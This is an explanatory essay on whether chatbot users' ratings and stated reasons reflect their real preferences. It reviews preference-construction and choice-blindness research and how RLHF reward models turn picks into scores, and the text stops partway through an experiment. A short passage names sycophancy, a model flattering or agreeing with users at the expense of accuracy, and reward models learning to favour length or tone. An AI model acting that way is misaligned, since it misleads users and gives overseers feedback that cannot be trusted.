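# Whether users' stated endorsements of chatbot answers reflect their actual preferences

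## What an endorsement is supposed to report

Companies that build chatbots ask users what they think of the answers. A user can click a thumbs-up, give a score, pick the better of two replies or write a line about why. An endorsement is any such response indicating that an answer is good or preferred. Companies use endorsements to compare versions of a chatbot and to train the next one, so it matters whether an endorsement reflects what the user wanted and why. Psychologists studied a broader form of this question for decades before chatbots existed, and much of the evidence comes from their experiments with bets, clothing and photographs of faces.

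Suppose a woman about to buy a used car asks a chatbot whether the timing belt is due for replacement at 110,000 kilometres, and it gives her two answers. Answer A is a firm yes, with a price for the job. Answer B is that it depends on the engine and she should check the manual. She picks A and types "it was more accurate" in the comment box.

She said that she picked A and that she did so because of its accuracy. Anyone who treats her endorsement as a guide to what helps her must also assume, though she didn't say so, that she would still want A after learning more.

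Any of these can fail while the others hold. Her mouse may have slipped, so that the record shows A even though she preferred B for its accuracy. Or she may have meant to pick A, and would stand by it next week, but chose it for its confident tone or because it came first. Or she may have chosen A for its accuracy, but might no longer stand by her choice once a mechanic tells her that this engine has a chain instead of a belt. She also couldn't check either answer when she clicked, so at most an impression of accuracy can have influenced her. A company that counts such comments as votes for accurate answers is therefore counting votes for answers that seemed accurate.

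Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. To test whether people notice a wrong record of their own choice, experimenters secretly swap it for another option. Failing to report the swap is called choice blindness. To find out whether accuracy drove a choice, researchers have to compare answers that differ in accuracy, length, tone and position, and see which differences the choices follow. Neither method can establish whether a user would still want the answer they chose later. That requires giving the user more information or waiting until they have acted on the answer.

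Her in-the-moment preference is the answer she favours while both are on the screen. Her reflective preference is the one she would favour after learning the relevant facts and having time to think. For the timing belt, it is about right to call the reflective preference real and the other a mistake, since the engine either has a belt or it doesn't. This works less well elsewhere. Someone who asks for a bedtime story and enjoys it has got what she wanted, and learning about plot construction later would not show otherwise. Reflective preferences are also hypothetical. Researchers can only approximate them by giving people some facts and some time, and a different selection of facts might well lead to a different verdict.

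### Whether the preference was there before the question

All of this assumes that the woman had a preference for her click to report. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Slovic reviewed some twenty-five years of experiments that put this assumption in doubt. People might read their preferences like a body temperature, as accurately as they can but perhaps with some bias. They might know them outright, as they know the multiplication table. Or they might form them while answering. Slovic thinks the research best fits this last view, called preference construction.

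His main evidence is an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average. Players first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often. Yet 87% of the players who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one, which implies the opposite preference.

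These reversals probably happen because the form of the question affects what people focus on. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the money they could win and adjust downward, usually too little. When choosing, they give more weight to the chance of winning. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as this explanation predicts.

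The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the finding and designed experiments to discredit it, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in market settings where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. People who rate chatbot answers seldom face any of these conditions. They may never find out that an answer was wrong, and there is no penalty for rating inconsistently.

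A second group of results is closer to what chatbot companies do. Slovic describes a problem about two road-safety programmes, one of which saves more lives at a higher cost per life. When researchers asked people to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other people instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen it. Choosing seems to favour the option that is better on the most important dimension, partly because such a choice is easy to justify. In a related experiment, people chose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but attached the higher cash value to the upgrade. Slovic groups rating scales with these matching tasks, so scoring two answers separately may be a different task from picking between them, and the results need not agree. It is a reasonable guess that accuracy, like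 clean air, gets more weight when a company asks people to pick an answer and say why.

By 2006 there was enough of this work for a book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*. Its central idea is that people work out what they want on the spot, using whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

The rival view is that people have stable preferences and report them with noise. Its best-known defender in this debate is the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, he accepts that construction often plays an important part, but argues that much of the evidence for it shows only that people are bad at judging an attribute in absolute terms and so rely on whatever comparison is available. A shopper may have no idea whether a pillow marked "medium" will suit him, yet know after one night's sleep. A commentary on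 his article, *The Synthesis of Preference*, summarizes the charge against constructionists as that they overstate their case, with experimenters often choosing methods that make an effect as likely as possible at the expense of realism. Constructionists replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that their theories never ruled out stable preferences, and that it is unclear what Simonson means by an "inherent" one.

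By that point the disagreement is mostly about how much and when, and for chatbots the answer surely varies with the request. A programmer who wants code in one language and no commentary had that preference before asking, but the car buyer had never compared two paragraphs about timing belts. Slovic's claim is about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and a good share of what people ask chatbots fits that description.

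Construction is a problem for reflective preferences as well. Slovic discusses the philosopher MacLean's argument about informed consent in medicine, which is that a doctor who explains the options helps construct the patient's preference, whether she means to or not, because she has to describe the options somehow. A researcher who tells a chatbot user "the relevant facts" likewise helps construct the user's preference. People also have several goals that do not convert into one another, so for some pairs of answers a person may never settle which she prefers, however long she thinks.

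### Four pairs of stockings

Whether accuracy caused the pick is a separate question from whether the preference was stable. The classic evidence on the first question comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what was presented as a consumer survey in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

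The two psychologists discovered the effect of position by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of garments. They were not sure why position mattered, but suggested that people may be used to shopping around and so hold off on choosing what they see early.

Their explanation for the wrong reasons applies beyond stockings. They argue that people asked why they chose something answer from a largely shared theory about what makes people choose, rather than from a memory of the process. Quality is a plausible reason to prefer stockings and position is not, so people cite quality. Another of their experiments supports this. They gave 152 students a harrowing passage from a novel, and some versions left out a description of a baby's messy crib. Cutting the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, yet 86% of those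 who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect. Both groups seem to have relied on a common idea of what ought to be moving.

One obvious objection is that the stocking task is too odd to show that people are generally ignorant of their reasons. The question implied a difference in quality that did not exist, and the cause people failed to name was a strange one. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked tasks in which they expected people to go wrong, but they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), makes a related point. The stocking task asks people about the causes of their decision, and someone can be ignorant of those while knowing how she went about deciding. That may defend introspection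 as philosophers understand it, but it is less help to a company that reads comments to learn the causes.

The better reply is experimental evidence that people have some insight into what drives their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes in a table. Afterwards people reported how much each attribute had counted, and the researchers compared those reports with the weights that best explained the actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Decision scientists who read a description of the homes task had guessed 0.44. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, were clearly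 worse at estimating that person's weights than the person was, so people were not merely inferring their weights from their own behaviour.

So the strong reading of the stocking study, that people have almost no insight into their choices, looks wrong. But Morris and colleagues tested people under conditions that made insight easier. The attributes were labeled in a table, the stakes were low, and the instructions told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They acknowledge that influences may be harder to notice when attributes are less explicit. In a chatbot answer, accuracy, length, tone and position are mixed together in prose, and users aren't told to pay attention to how they choose.

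Nisbett and Wilson also argue that people report the causes of their choices accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Accuracy is a highly plausible reason for preferring an answer, so people will tend to cite it whether they chose the answer for its accuracy or for a less respectable reason. "It was more accurate" is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of why someone preferred an answer.

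### From a pick to a score

Besides monitoring endorsements, companies use them to train chatbots, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In the standard version described in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people read a prompt and two answers and pick the better one. These people are often paid annotators, who don't need the advice themselves and never experience the results of following it. The paper uses a public dataset from the company Anthropic that has 160,800 such pairs for training, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer.

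Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the picks to give any answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and P is the probability that a person picks A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The formula therefore predicts that people will pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a lead of 3 for A gives about 95. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73.

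Training works in the opposite direction, starting from the picks and adjusting the scores to make those picks probable. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer that the person chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the recorded pick is A and 1.31 if it is B. The less probable pick changes the scores more, whether the person chose it after careful thought or clicked it by mistake. Experiments that deliberately corrupt labels can test how many wrong ones a reward model tolerates. Developers then use the finished scores to train the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, or have it produce several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

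The formula treats preference like body temperature. It assumes that each answer has a hidden quality and that each pick is a noisy reading of it. As Wu points out, the usual practice also makes the stronger assumption that it doesn't matter who was asked or how, so one judgement per pair is enough. The casino players are a counterexample for bets. The score also doesn't show whether a split of 73 to 27 came from people who all waver, or from 73 who firmly want A and 27 who just as firmly want B.

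The formula doesn't represent why a person picked A or what she thought of it a week later. If people favour answers for a feature of the text that has nothing to do with quality, such as length or tone, the reward model will learn to reward that feature. The effect of an answer's position is easier to deal with, because developers can shuffle the order so that it averages out across many pairs.

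Sycophancy and over-reliance make this a practical worry. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Over-reliance occurs when a user accepts an AI's wrong answer. The car buyer might have run into both at once if she had mentioned in her question that she was fairly sure the belt needed replacing.

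## Experiments in which people defend a choice they did not make

Researchers can test whether people remember their reasons or work them out on the spot by asking them to explain a choice they never made. People who answer from memory should object, while those who work out their reasons on the spot, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers seem to have done, may explain the wrong choice without difficulty. A group at Lund University in Sweden ran this test using a card trick.

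### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After the participant pointed at one, the experimenter laid both pictures face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For six of the pairs, the experimenter asked the participant to pick it up and say why they had chosen it.

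In three of those six cases, called swap trials, the participant picked up the face they had just rejected. The experimenter had hidden a copy of the opposite face behind each card. He slid the copy across and covered the original with his sleeve. The picture was out of sight for about two seconds. The swaps always came at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs.

The experimenters counted a swap as concurrently detected if the participant gave any sign at the time that something was wrong. They excluded two people who had seen through the trick because it was performed clumsily. Participants concurrently detected 46 of the remaining 354 swaps (13%). A swap counted as retrospectively detected if the participant reported it only when questioned afterwards. The interviewer first asked what participants thought of the experiment, then whether anything had seemed odd, and finally explained the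 trick. Participants who then said they had noticed something could look through the pictures and point out the altered ones. Including these late reports, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Some may have noticed a swap and kept quiet, which is called covert detection, and researchers still dispute how often that happens.

Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair of faces, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time noticed more of the swaps, but even when the two faces were clearly different, they caught at most 27% as they happened. The similarity of the faces made no detectable difference overall, which is odd if people were confusing one face with the other. Participants also seem to have been paying attention to the faces. In a small earlier version on a computer, an eye tracker confirmed that participants looked at them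 both before choosing and while explaining their choice.

The percentages depend on how suspicious people are, because someone who catches one swap starts watching for the next. In another of the computer versions, the detection rate fell from 32% to 20% when the researchers excluded all trials after each person's first detection. They were sure that most people would spot the swaps immediately if told to look for them. The experiment tests people who have no reason to check, and most people rating a chatbot's answer are in the same position.

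People also overestimate their ability to notice a switch. Before revealing the trick, the experimenters described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing and asked whether they would have caught the switch, and 84% said yes.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, found the same basic result in a computer version with Chinese students. In one experiment, 60 students caught 34% of the swaps between neutral faces, counting late reports, and 18% of those between sad faces. Detection varied widely among students. With the neutral faces, 27 caught none of their three swaps and eight caught all of them.

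### What people said about the wrong face

Johansson and his co-workers expected people to hesitate more, give less detail and perhaps laugh nervously when explaining a swapped choice. They gave transcripts to independent raters who did not know which trials were swaps. The raters found no difference in laughter, in the use of past or present tense, or in how often people gave no reason. The explanations were also about equally long, and the raters judged them equally emotional, specific and certain. The only difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

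The ratings for emotion, detail and certainty were near the middle of the scale, so people put at least some effort into their explanations. This makes it less likely that the two sets of explanations looked alike only because everyone said whatever would get them through the task.

Most of the explanations, such as "She has a nice face", were too general to show which picture they were based on. But some people mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair, which cannot have caused his choice. Giving such a reason without intending to deceive is called confabulation. Here, unusually, an experimenter can prove that one person confabulated about one choice, whereas in the stocking study researchers could only show it for shoppers as a group.

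Other participants mentioned a feature that only the original face had. For example, a participant might say she chose a woman for her smile while holding a picture of a woman who looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call this an unquestionable case of truthful report, which slightly overstates the evidence. The explanation shows that the participant still remembered something about the original face, but not that the smile caused her choice. She might have liked the shape of the face and mentioned the smile because a smile is a good reason to like someone.

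Raters can sort explanations this way only after a swap. On an ordinary trial, the participant is holding the face they chose, so if they mention dark hair, raters can't tell whether they remembered that reason or made it up while looking at the picture. The comments that chatbot companies collect all have this problem, because the companies don't swap the answers.

### Jam, tea and moral opinions

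Faces might be a special case because people take them in as a whole and find them hard to put into words. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, therefore set up a tasting stand in a supermarket in Lund and tested 180 shoppers. Each shopper compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. They scored each sample out of ten, said which they preferred, and then tried that one again while explaining why. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different variety in each half. For either the jam or the tea, an experimenter secretly turned both jars over while putting them back, so the second sample came from the variety the shopper had rejected.

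Shoppers objected on the spot in about 14% of the swaps, for both jam and tea. In another 6 or 7%, they said later that they had noticed. The total rises to about a third if it includes cases in which someone remarked that the sample now seemed stronger or sweeter, even if they never suspected a different product. This time, shoppers caught the swap more often with the most different pairs than with the most similar. But they still caught fewer than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between mango tea and tea that smelled of aniseed.

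Participants found the samples fairly easy to tell apart, giving average ease ratings of 7.3 out of ten for jam and 8.0 for tea. Their confidence in their choice averaged 8.0 for both, and it was no lower after an unnoticed swap than after a real choice. Asking users how sure they are of a rating would therefore do little to help a company find the ratings that went wrong in this way.

Half of the shoppers knew that they would take home a full jar or packet of the product they chose. The researchers expected these shoppers to be more careful because the choice mattered more to them. The gift made no difference for jam, but for tea, shoppers who expected it caught 20% of the swaps and the others caught 46%. Perhaps people about to receive a present are reluctant to complain. The researchers think it more likely that some shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed swaps they had missed.

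Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, tested the role of importance more directly with 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16. Some pupils believed that their headmaster would use their answers to decide on new classroom furniture and other changes at the school. The computer showed each pupil the chair they had rejected as the one they had picked. Only 11% of the pupils who thought the choice counted objected at the time, compared with 10% of the rest. With one swap per pupil and so few objections, the study could have missed a modest effect. More than half of each group identified the swap in a later questionnaire, which told them that some participants' choices had been altered. The gap between objections at the time and later detection is much larger than in the first face study, which is one reason the dispute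 over covert detection matters.

Choosing a chair or a jam is a matter of taste, but people argue about moral opinions and may have held them for years. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a two-page survey on a clipboard, with twelve statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half of the participants rated general principles, and the others rated concrete issues from the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

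A slip of paper lightly glued to the first page showed some of the statements and covered their opposites. When the participant folded that page behind the clipboard to get to the next, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off the page. When the participant later turned back, their ratings were next to statements that now meant the opposite, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted". The experimenter asked them to read three of their answers aloud, two of which had been reversed. The experimenter also repeated each position back ("so you do agree that...?") and asked them to explain it.

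For the general principles, participants caught 34% of the reversals immediately and 44% when later reports are included. For the news issues, the figures were 49% and 50%. Those who objected assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost never suspected a trick. Still, 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. Their opinions were not nearly neutral to begin with, since an accepted reversal moved the person's stated opinion by an average of 4.4 points on a scale from 1 to 9.

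Many participants went on to argue for the reversed position. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original answers and judged where each speaker stood. They unanimously judged that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The strength of the argument also followed the reversed rating, so people supported a statement about as strongly as they had originally opposed it. The correlation between the raters' estimates and the reversed ratings was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for unaltered answers.

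This result bears on written feedback. If a form shows users the rating they gave and asks them to explain it, a comment that fits the rating is weak evidence that the rating was right, because people can write a fitting comment for a rating they never gave.

The group then tested political attitudes a week before a national election and reported that the method strongly influenced how people intended to vote.

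### Why people catch more reversed opinions than swapped faces

People caught a third to a half of the moral reversals as they happened, compared with 13% of the swapped faces. The most natural explanation is that they hold moral opinions more firmly. The survey provides some evidence for this, since people were more likely to catch a reversal the further their rating was from the middle of the scale. People who described themselves as politically active also caught more reversals on statements about current issues than on statements about general principles.

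But how firmly people held an opinion only partly explains whether they noticed a reversal. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than anyone else, and participants accepted 31% of the reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale. People with extreme ratings also had a bigger change to notice, because a reversal turns a 9 into a 1 but a 6 only into a 4. Hall and colleagues point out that the link between strength of opinion and detection might disappear if every rating moved by the same amount.

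The two tasks also differ in other ways. A participant can prefer one face and still like both, so someone who picks up the rejected face may find it attractive enough and see nothing to object to. But someone who thinks the state should not read people's e-mail cannot consistently agree that it should. Participants in the survey also read the reversed statement aloud and heard the experimenter repeat it. They could easily object without embarrassment, because ticking the wrong box is a common mistake.

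A study of faces from a different laboratory suggests that such features of the task matter considerably. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found twenty women's faces, from 1 to 10. Two seconds after each rating, the computer showed the face and the rating again, and for ten of the faces participants had to give a reason for the rating. The computer had changed three of those ten ratings by three points. Participants caught 40.5% of these changes immediately, which is close to the rate for moral opinions. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the moral survey doesn't establish that people know their opinions well and their tastes badly.

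Choosing between two paragraphs from a chatbot may be more like choosing between two faces, because both may be acceptable and the user may have no firm view of either. Scoring one answer on a familiar subject may be more like answering the survey, and users would probably catch a reversed score more often. Researchers have since run a swap test on AI answers.

Sagana's team also tested whether people miss these changes because they have forgotten their original ratings. After some unrelated questionnaires, participants were told that some of their ratings had been altered, but not which ones, and tried to recall the originals. For the altered faces, 84.5% of their answers were within one point of the original rating and 9.5% were within one point of the false one. They recalled the exact rating in 46% of cases, about as often for altered faces as for the others. Those who had missed a change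 did so 43% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had caught it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

So participants could mostly still recall their original ratings, but had not compared them with the ones on the screen. The study acknowledges that they may instead have judged the faces afresh. Even then, the false ratings had done little to change what they thought of the faces, though their answers did shift slightly towards the false numbers.

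### Whether the swap changes what people want later

Those participants knew about the alterations before they answered again. A swap can have a much larger effect when people don't know about it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people, mostly students, and then showed them all the pairs again without any swaps. When there had been no swap the first time, people chose the same face again 93% of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice only 57% of the time. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they did so only 44% of the time, so more than half the time they chose the face they had originally rejected.

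Comparing noticed with unnoticed swaps could be misleading, because people may be more likely to miss a swap when they had little preference between the faces, and they would also be most likely to change their minds in those cases anyway. The drop from 93% to 57% does not have this problem, because it includes every swap, noticed or not, and the experimenters assigned the swaps at random.

A simpler explanation is that people often come to like what they have seen more of, and a swap trial makes them look at the rejected face for several extra seconds. A second experiment tested this with two groups of 20. One group went through the usual swaps. The other held a picture for ten seconds, sometimes of the face they had chosen and sometimes of the one they had rejected, with no deception about which it was. People who had held the rejected face later stuck to their original choice 78% of the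 time, compared with 62% after a swap, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Consistency was also ten percentage points lower after holding the rejected face than after holding the chosen one. That gap could be chance in groups this small, but extra viewing may account for part of the change.

Johansson and colleagues conclude that people work out what they like partly from what they believe they chose. The researchers can't say how much of the effect comes from that belief and how much from explaining the choice aloud. The distinction would matter to designers of feedback forms, because asking for a reason might strengthen a preference that the user barely had.

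A later experiment from the same laboratory gave weaker support for the idea that accepting a swapped choice changes later preferences. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2023), 80 people chose between faces on a computer by moving the cursor to the one they preferred. They could then click a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face". They almost never used it after ordinary trials, but after a plain swap they still accepted the wrong face 77% of the time. When they later saw some of the same pairs again, the plain swaps had no significant effect on what they chose. The data were too uncertain to rule out an effect, so the change in preference looks less dependable than the failure to object.

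The experiment also included reverse trials, in which the computer pushed the cursor to the wrong side but then showed the face the person had wanted. People rejected that face 59% of the time and were later less likely to choose it. They seem to judge what they chose partly by whether the movement felt right. When the cursor went to the wrong side and the wrong face appeared, they accepted the face only 27% of the time. If chatbot users behave similarly, they will correct most mouse slips they feel, provided the interface lets them, and overlook most errors that occur after a correct click.

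Vogel and colleagues mention earlier work in which a changed preference lasted at least a week, the longest interval they give.

### What a swap can and cannot prove

A detailed, confident reason does not prove that the person made the choice it explains. The face studies and the moral survey both support this, even though nobody knows exactly why people miss the swaps. A company therefore can't tell which comments are trustworthy by how articulate they are.

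People who defend the wrong face may still have preferred one of the two. Johansson and his co-workers argue that people who chose the same face again 93% of the time must have had some preference. That figure is not decisive, because if believing that one chose a face makes one like it more, a person who chose at random the first time might well stick to the choice afterwards. The jam stand provides stronger evidence. Shoppers who had scored the two jams further apart were more likely to catch a swap, and meaningless scores could not have predicted that. The same pattern did not appear for tea, however.

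Hall and his co-authors consider a similar proposal for moral opinions: count an attitude as real only if the person holding it would notice that their stated answer had been reversed. They resist it because it would imply that half the Swedish population has no articulate views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. That conclusion is awkward but could still be true. A stronger objection is that someone can have a real opinion and fail to check whether a sheet of paper in her own handwriting reports it correctly, just as people with firm views on their salary do not read every payslip.

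The experiments also do not show that the reasons people ordinarily give are false. In 2005 the Lund group raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting the exception, which they called a radical reading of their results. That reading would follow only if explanations that sound alike were equally likely to be wrong. In a swap trial, the experimenter asks people to explain an item they did not choose, but outside the laboratory people are nearly always explaining the item they chose. Reasons they work out by looking at that item may therefore be correct, and the accurate self-reports that Morris and colleagues found in choices between homes suggest that they sometimes are.

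If the car buyer had written that she liked getting a price for the job, her comment would show that she had noticed something specific to Answer A, since only A gave a price. It still wouldn't show that she picked A because of the price.

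## Whether people miss the swap or only fail to mention it

Detection rates in swap experiments count only the swaps people report, but someone can notice a swap without mentioning it. A participant holding the wrong photograph may not want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake, may think she pointed at the wrong picture herself, or may like both faces well enough not to object. In each case, the experimenter records a missed swap. Moore and Haggard raised this objection in a 2006 commentary on the Lund group's work. If they are right, the 13% from the first face study measures how often people speak up, and the share who notice could be much higher.

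Asking people at the end of the session whether they noticed the swap, as the Lund group did, only partly solves the problem. People who kept quiet out of politeness may still not admit they noticed, and people who missed the swap may claim they noticed it once they have heard about it.

People may also fail to mention the swap for reasons other than noticing it and keeping quiet. They may never compare what they get with what they chose, they may have forgotten their choice, or they may have had so little preference that either option would do.

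Each explanation predicts something different. If people notice the swaps and keep quiet, they should be able to pick out the swapped trials later, and they should report nearly every swap when asked to look for them. If they forget what they chose, looking for swaps shouldn't help much, and they should also do badly when asked to recall their original choice. If they don't compare what they are shown with what they chose, they should remember their choice and catch many more swaps once they start checking. If they are indifferent, they should let swaps pass mainly when the options are close or when they were unsure to begin with. More than one explanation may be true, even of the same person on different trials.

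### What silent participants remembered

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two experiments to find people who notice a swap and say nothing. In the first, 41 people saw 30 pairs of photographs and picked the one in each pair they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. In eight trials, the computer then showed them the photograph they had rejected as their choice. They looked at it for five seconds while an eye tracker measured their pupils, and then explained their choice aloud. The researchers told participants about the swaps only afterwards, then gave them a sheet with all 30 pairs and asked them to mark the swapped ones.

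Participants reported 185 of the 328 swaps (56%) as they happened. On the sheet they marked 277 (84%), including 115 of the 138 that had passed without any hint of an objection. They wrongly marked only about 3% of the ordinary pairs, so they weren't guessing. The ten people who had reported no swaps as they happened marked an average of 6.7 of the eight on the sheet, about as many as everyone else.

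The researchers also asked why people had kept quiet. Nine of those ten said they took the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment. Most participants who had reported only some of the swaps said they thought they had pressed the wrong key. One participant was audibly surprised by the first two swaps but still gave reasons for the picture on the screen.

Covert detection therefore happens. At least three of the ten silent participants mentioned the wrong pictures before the researchers had explained anything, and this evidence doesn't depend on the memory test. But the memory test probably exaggerates how common covert detection was. People who miss a change can often still recall their original answer, as in the experiment by Sagana and colleagues. A participant at Tübingen could miss a swap, then look at the sheet, remember choosing the lighthouse and talking about the harbour, and work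 out that the computer had switched the pictures. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that people may have reasoned backwards in this way.

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as most earlier studies had, and asked 23 people which face they found more attractive. They reported 60% of the swaps at the time, slightly more than in the first experiment. But on the sheet they marked only 43% of the swaps, including 20 of the 68 they had not mentioned (29%). The paper combines the two experiments and estimates that people had noticed 65.5% of all unreported swaps. That average describes neither experiment well, since the rate was 83% for colour photographs and 29% for faces.

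For faces, however, the memory test probably misses some swaps that participants noticed but didn't mention. Participants later marked only 53% of the swaps they had reported aloud, even though they had certainly noticed those. If they forgot the unmentioned ones at the same rate, they would have noticed roughly half of the swaps they didn't report.

How much of this carries over to the original card trick is unclear. Participants at Tübingen saw eight swaps instead of three, and they had five seconds to look at each wrong picture before speaking. They reported more than half of the swaps aloud, so the two procedures differ a good deal even without counting swaps that people noticed but didn't mention. A computer can also malfunction, unlike a photograph slid across a table. On the other hand, complaining to a person who has just handed over a picture is more awkward than complaining about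 a computer. The first experiment also asked people to guess the result of a contest rather than say what they liked, so someone who then saw the other photograph might reasonably suppose that the computer was showing the winner.

### What wider pupils show

The researchers measured participants' pupils because pupils widen when people are surprised. In both experiments, pupils were wider after a swap than on ordinary trials, whether or not participants reported the swap. Pupil size distinguished swapped from ordinary trials only modestly well, correctly 65.5% of the time in the first experiment and 61% in the second. It did not predict whether a participant would report the swap.

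Grassi and colleagues conclude that people were surprised by the swaps they didn't report, and therefore knew about them. The measurements are consistent with that, but pupils also widen with mental effort, and a person's eyes might react to a mismatch she never becomes aware of. An earlier study by Pärnamets and others (2023) also found wider pupils on unreported swaps, and interpreted them as a sign of effort without awareness. That study had no memory test, so people may have silently noticed many of the swaps they didn't report.

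The swaps that people neither reported nor remembered could have shown whether people miss the swap or only fail to mention it, but the results were inconclusive. The researchers had predicted pupils of ordinary size on these trials because they assumed nobody had noticed anything. In the first experiment, only 11 people contributed such trials, 16 in all, and their pupils were not reliably wider. The researchers calculated that a group that small gives less than a 60% chance of detecting a moderate effect. In the second experiment, contrary to the prediction, pupils were about as wide on these trials as on reported ones. Either people had noticed those swaps and forgotten them within the session, or their pupils responded to something they hadn't noticed. Neither experiment tested people who knowingly looked at a picture they had rejected, so some of the widening might come from seeing a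 less familiar or less attractive picture.

Brain scans have not resolved this either. Grassi and colleagues cite a scanning study in which swaps produced activity in regions that respond to errors and surprise. But Vogel's doctoral thesis from Lund, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (2024), which includes the study, links that activity to the swaps people detected. Among the 57 people scanned, missed swaps came with no increases in activity, only decreases towards the back of the brain. This is some evidence against silent noticing. However, a second analysis, covering the moments when people silently explained their choice, found more activity for missed swaps than for ordinary trials in regions that Vogel associates with checking memories and understanding other people. He suggests that a true memory of the choice conflicted with a false belief about it.

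### People with no reason to keep quiet

Another experiment in the thesis tests the objection more directly, by removing most reasons to stay silent. Vogel and his co-workers had 200 people choose between faces online, with eight swaps each. Participants could reject a wrong face by clicking a button. Half of them knew nothing about swaps. The experimenters told the other half that swaps would occur and asked them to catch as many as they could.

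Unwarned participants missed 58% of the swaps, and warned participants still missed 24%. The warned participants knew that the experiment included wrong pictures and had instructions to report them, so neither politeness nor a belief that the swaps were intended can explain the 24%. Some online participants may have been clicking through carelessly, but that would still mean they failed to notice the swaps. Grassi and his co-authors therefore go too far when they write that their results suggest no failure of detection.

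The comparison also puts a rough limit on how often people in this task noticed a swap without mentioning it. Unwarned participants let 58% of swaps pass. People who aren't looking for swaps presumably miss at least as many as people who are, so at least 24 of those 58 percentage points were real misses, and at most 34 were swaps that people noticed but didn't mention. The true share is probably smaller than 34 points, because a warning also makes people check more carefully.

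People who had not been warned were less likely to catch their first swap the later it came. A run of correct pictures seems to make people trust the computer. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (Vogel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report of this research, proposed that people weigh any sense that something is off against their trust in what they are shown, and accept the wrong face when their trust is stronger.

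### Trust in the experimenter

If that is right, people should report more swaps to an experimenter who seems likely to make mistakes. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, with swaps at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the task after the eighth pair. An actor posing as a researcher then either fixed the problem confidently or admitted that he didn't really know how.

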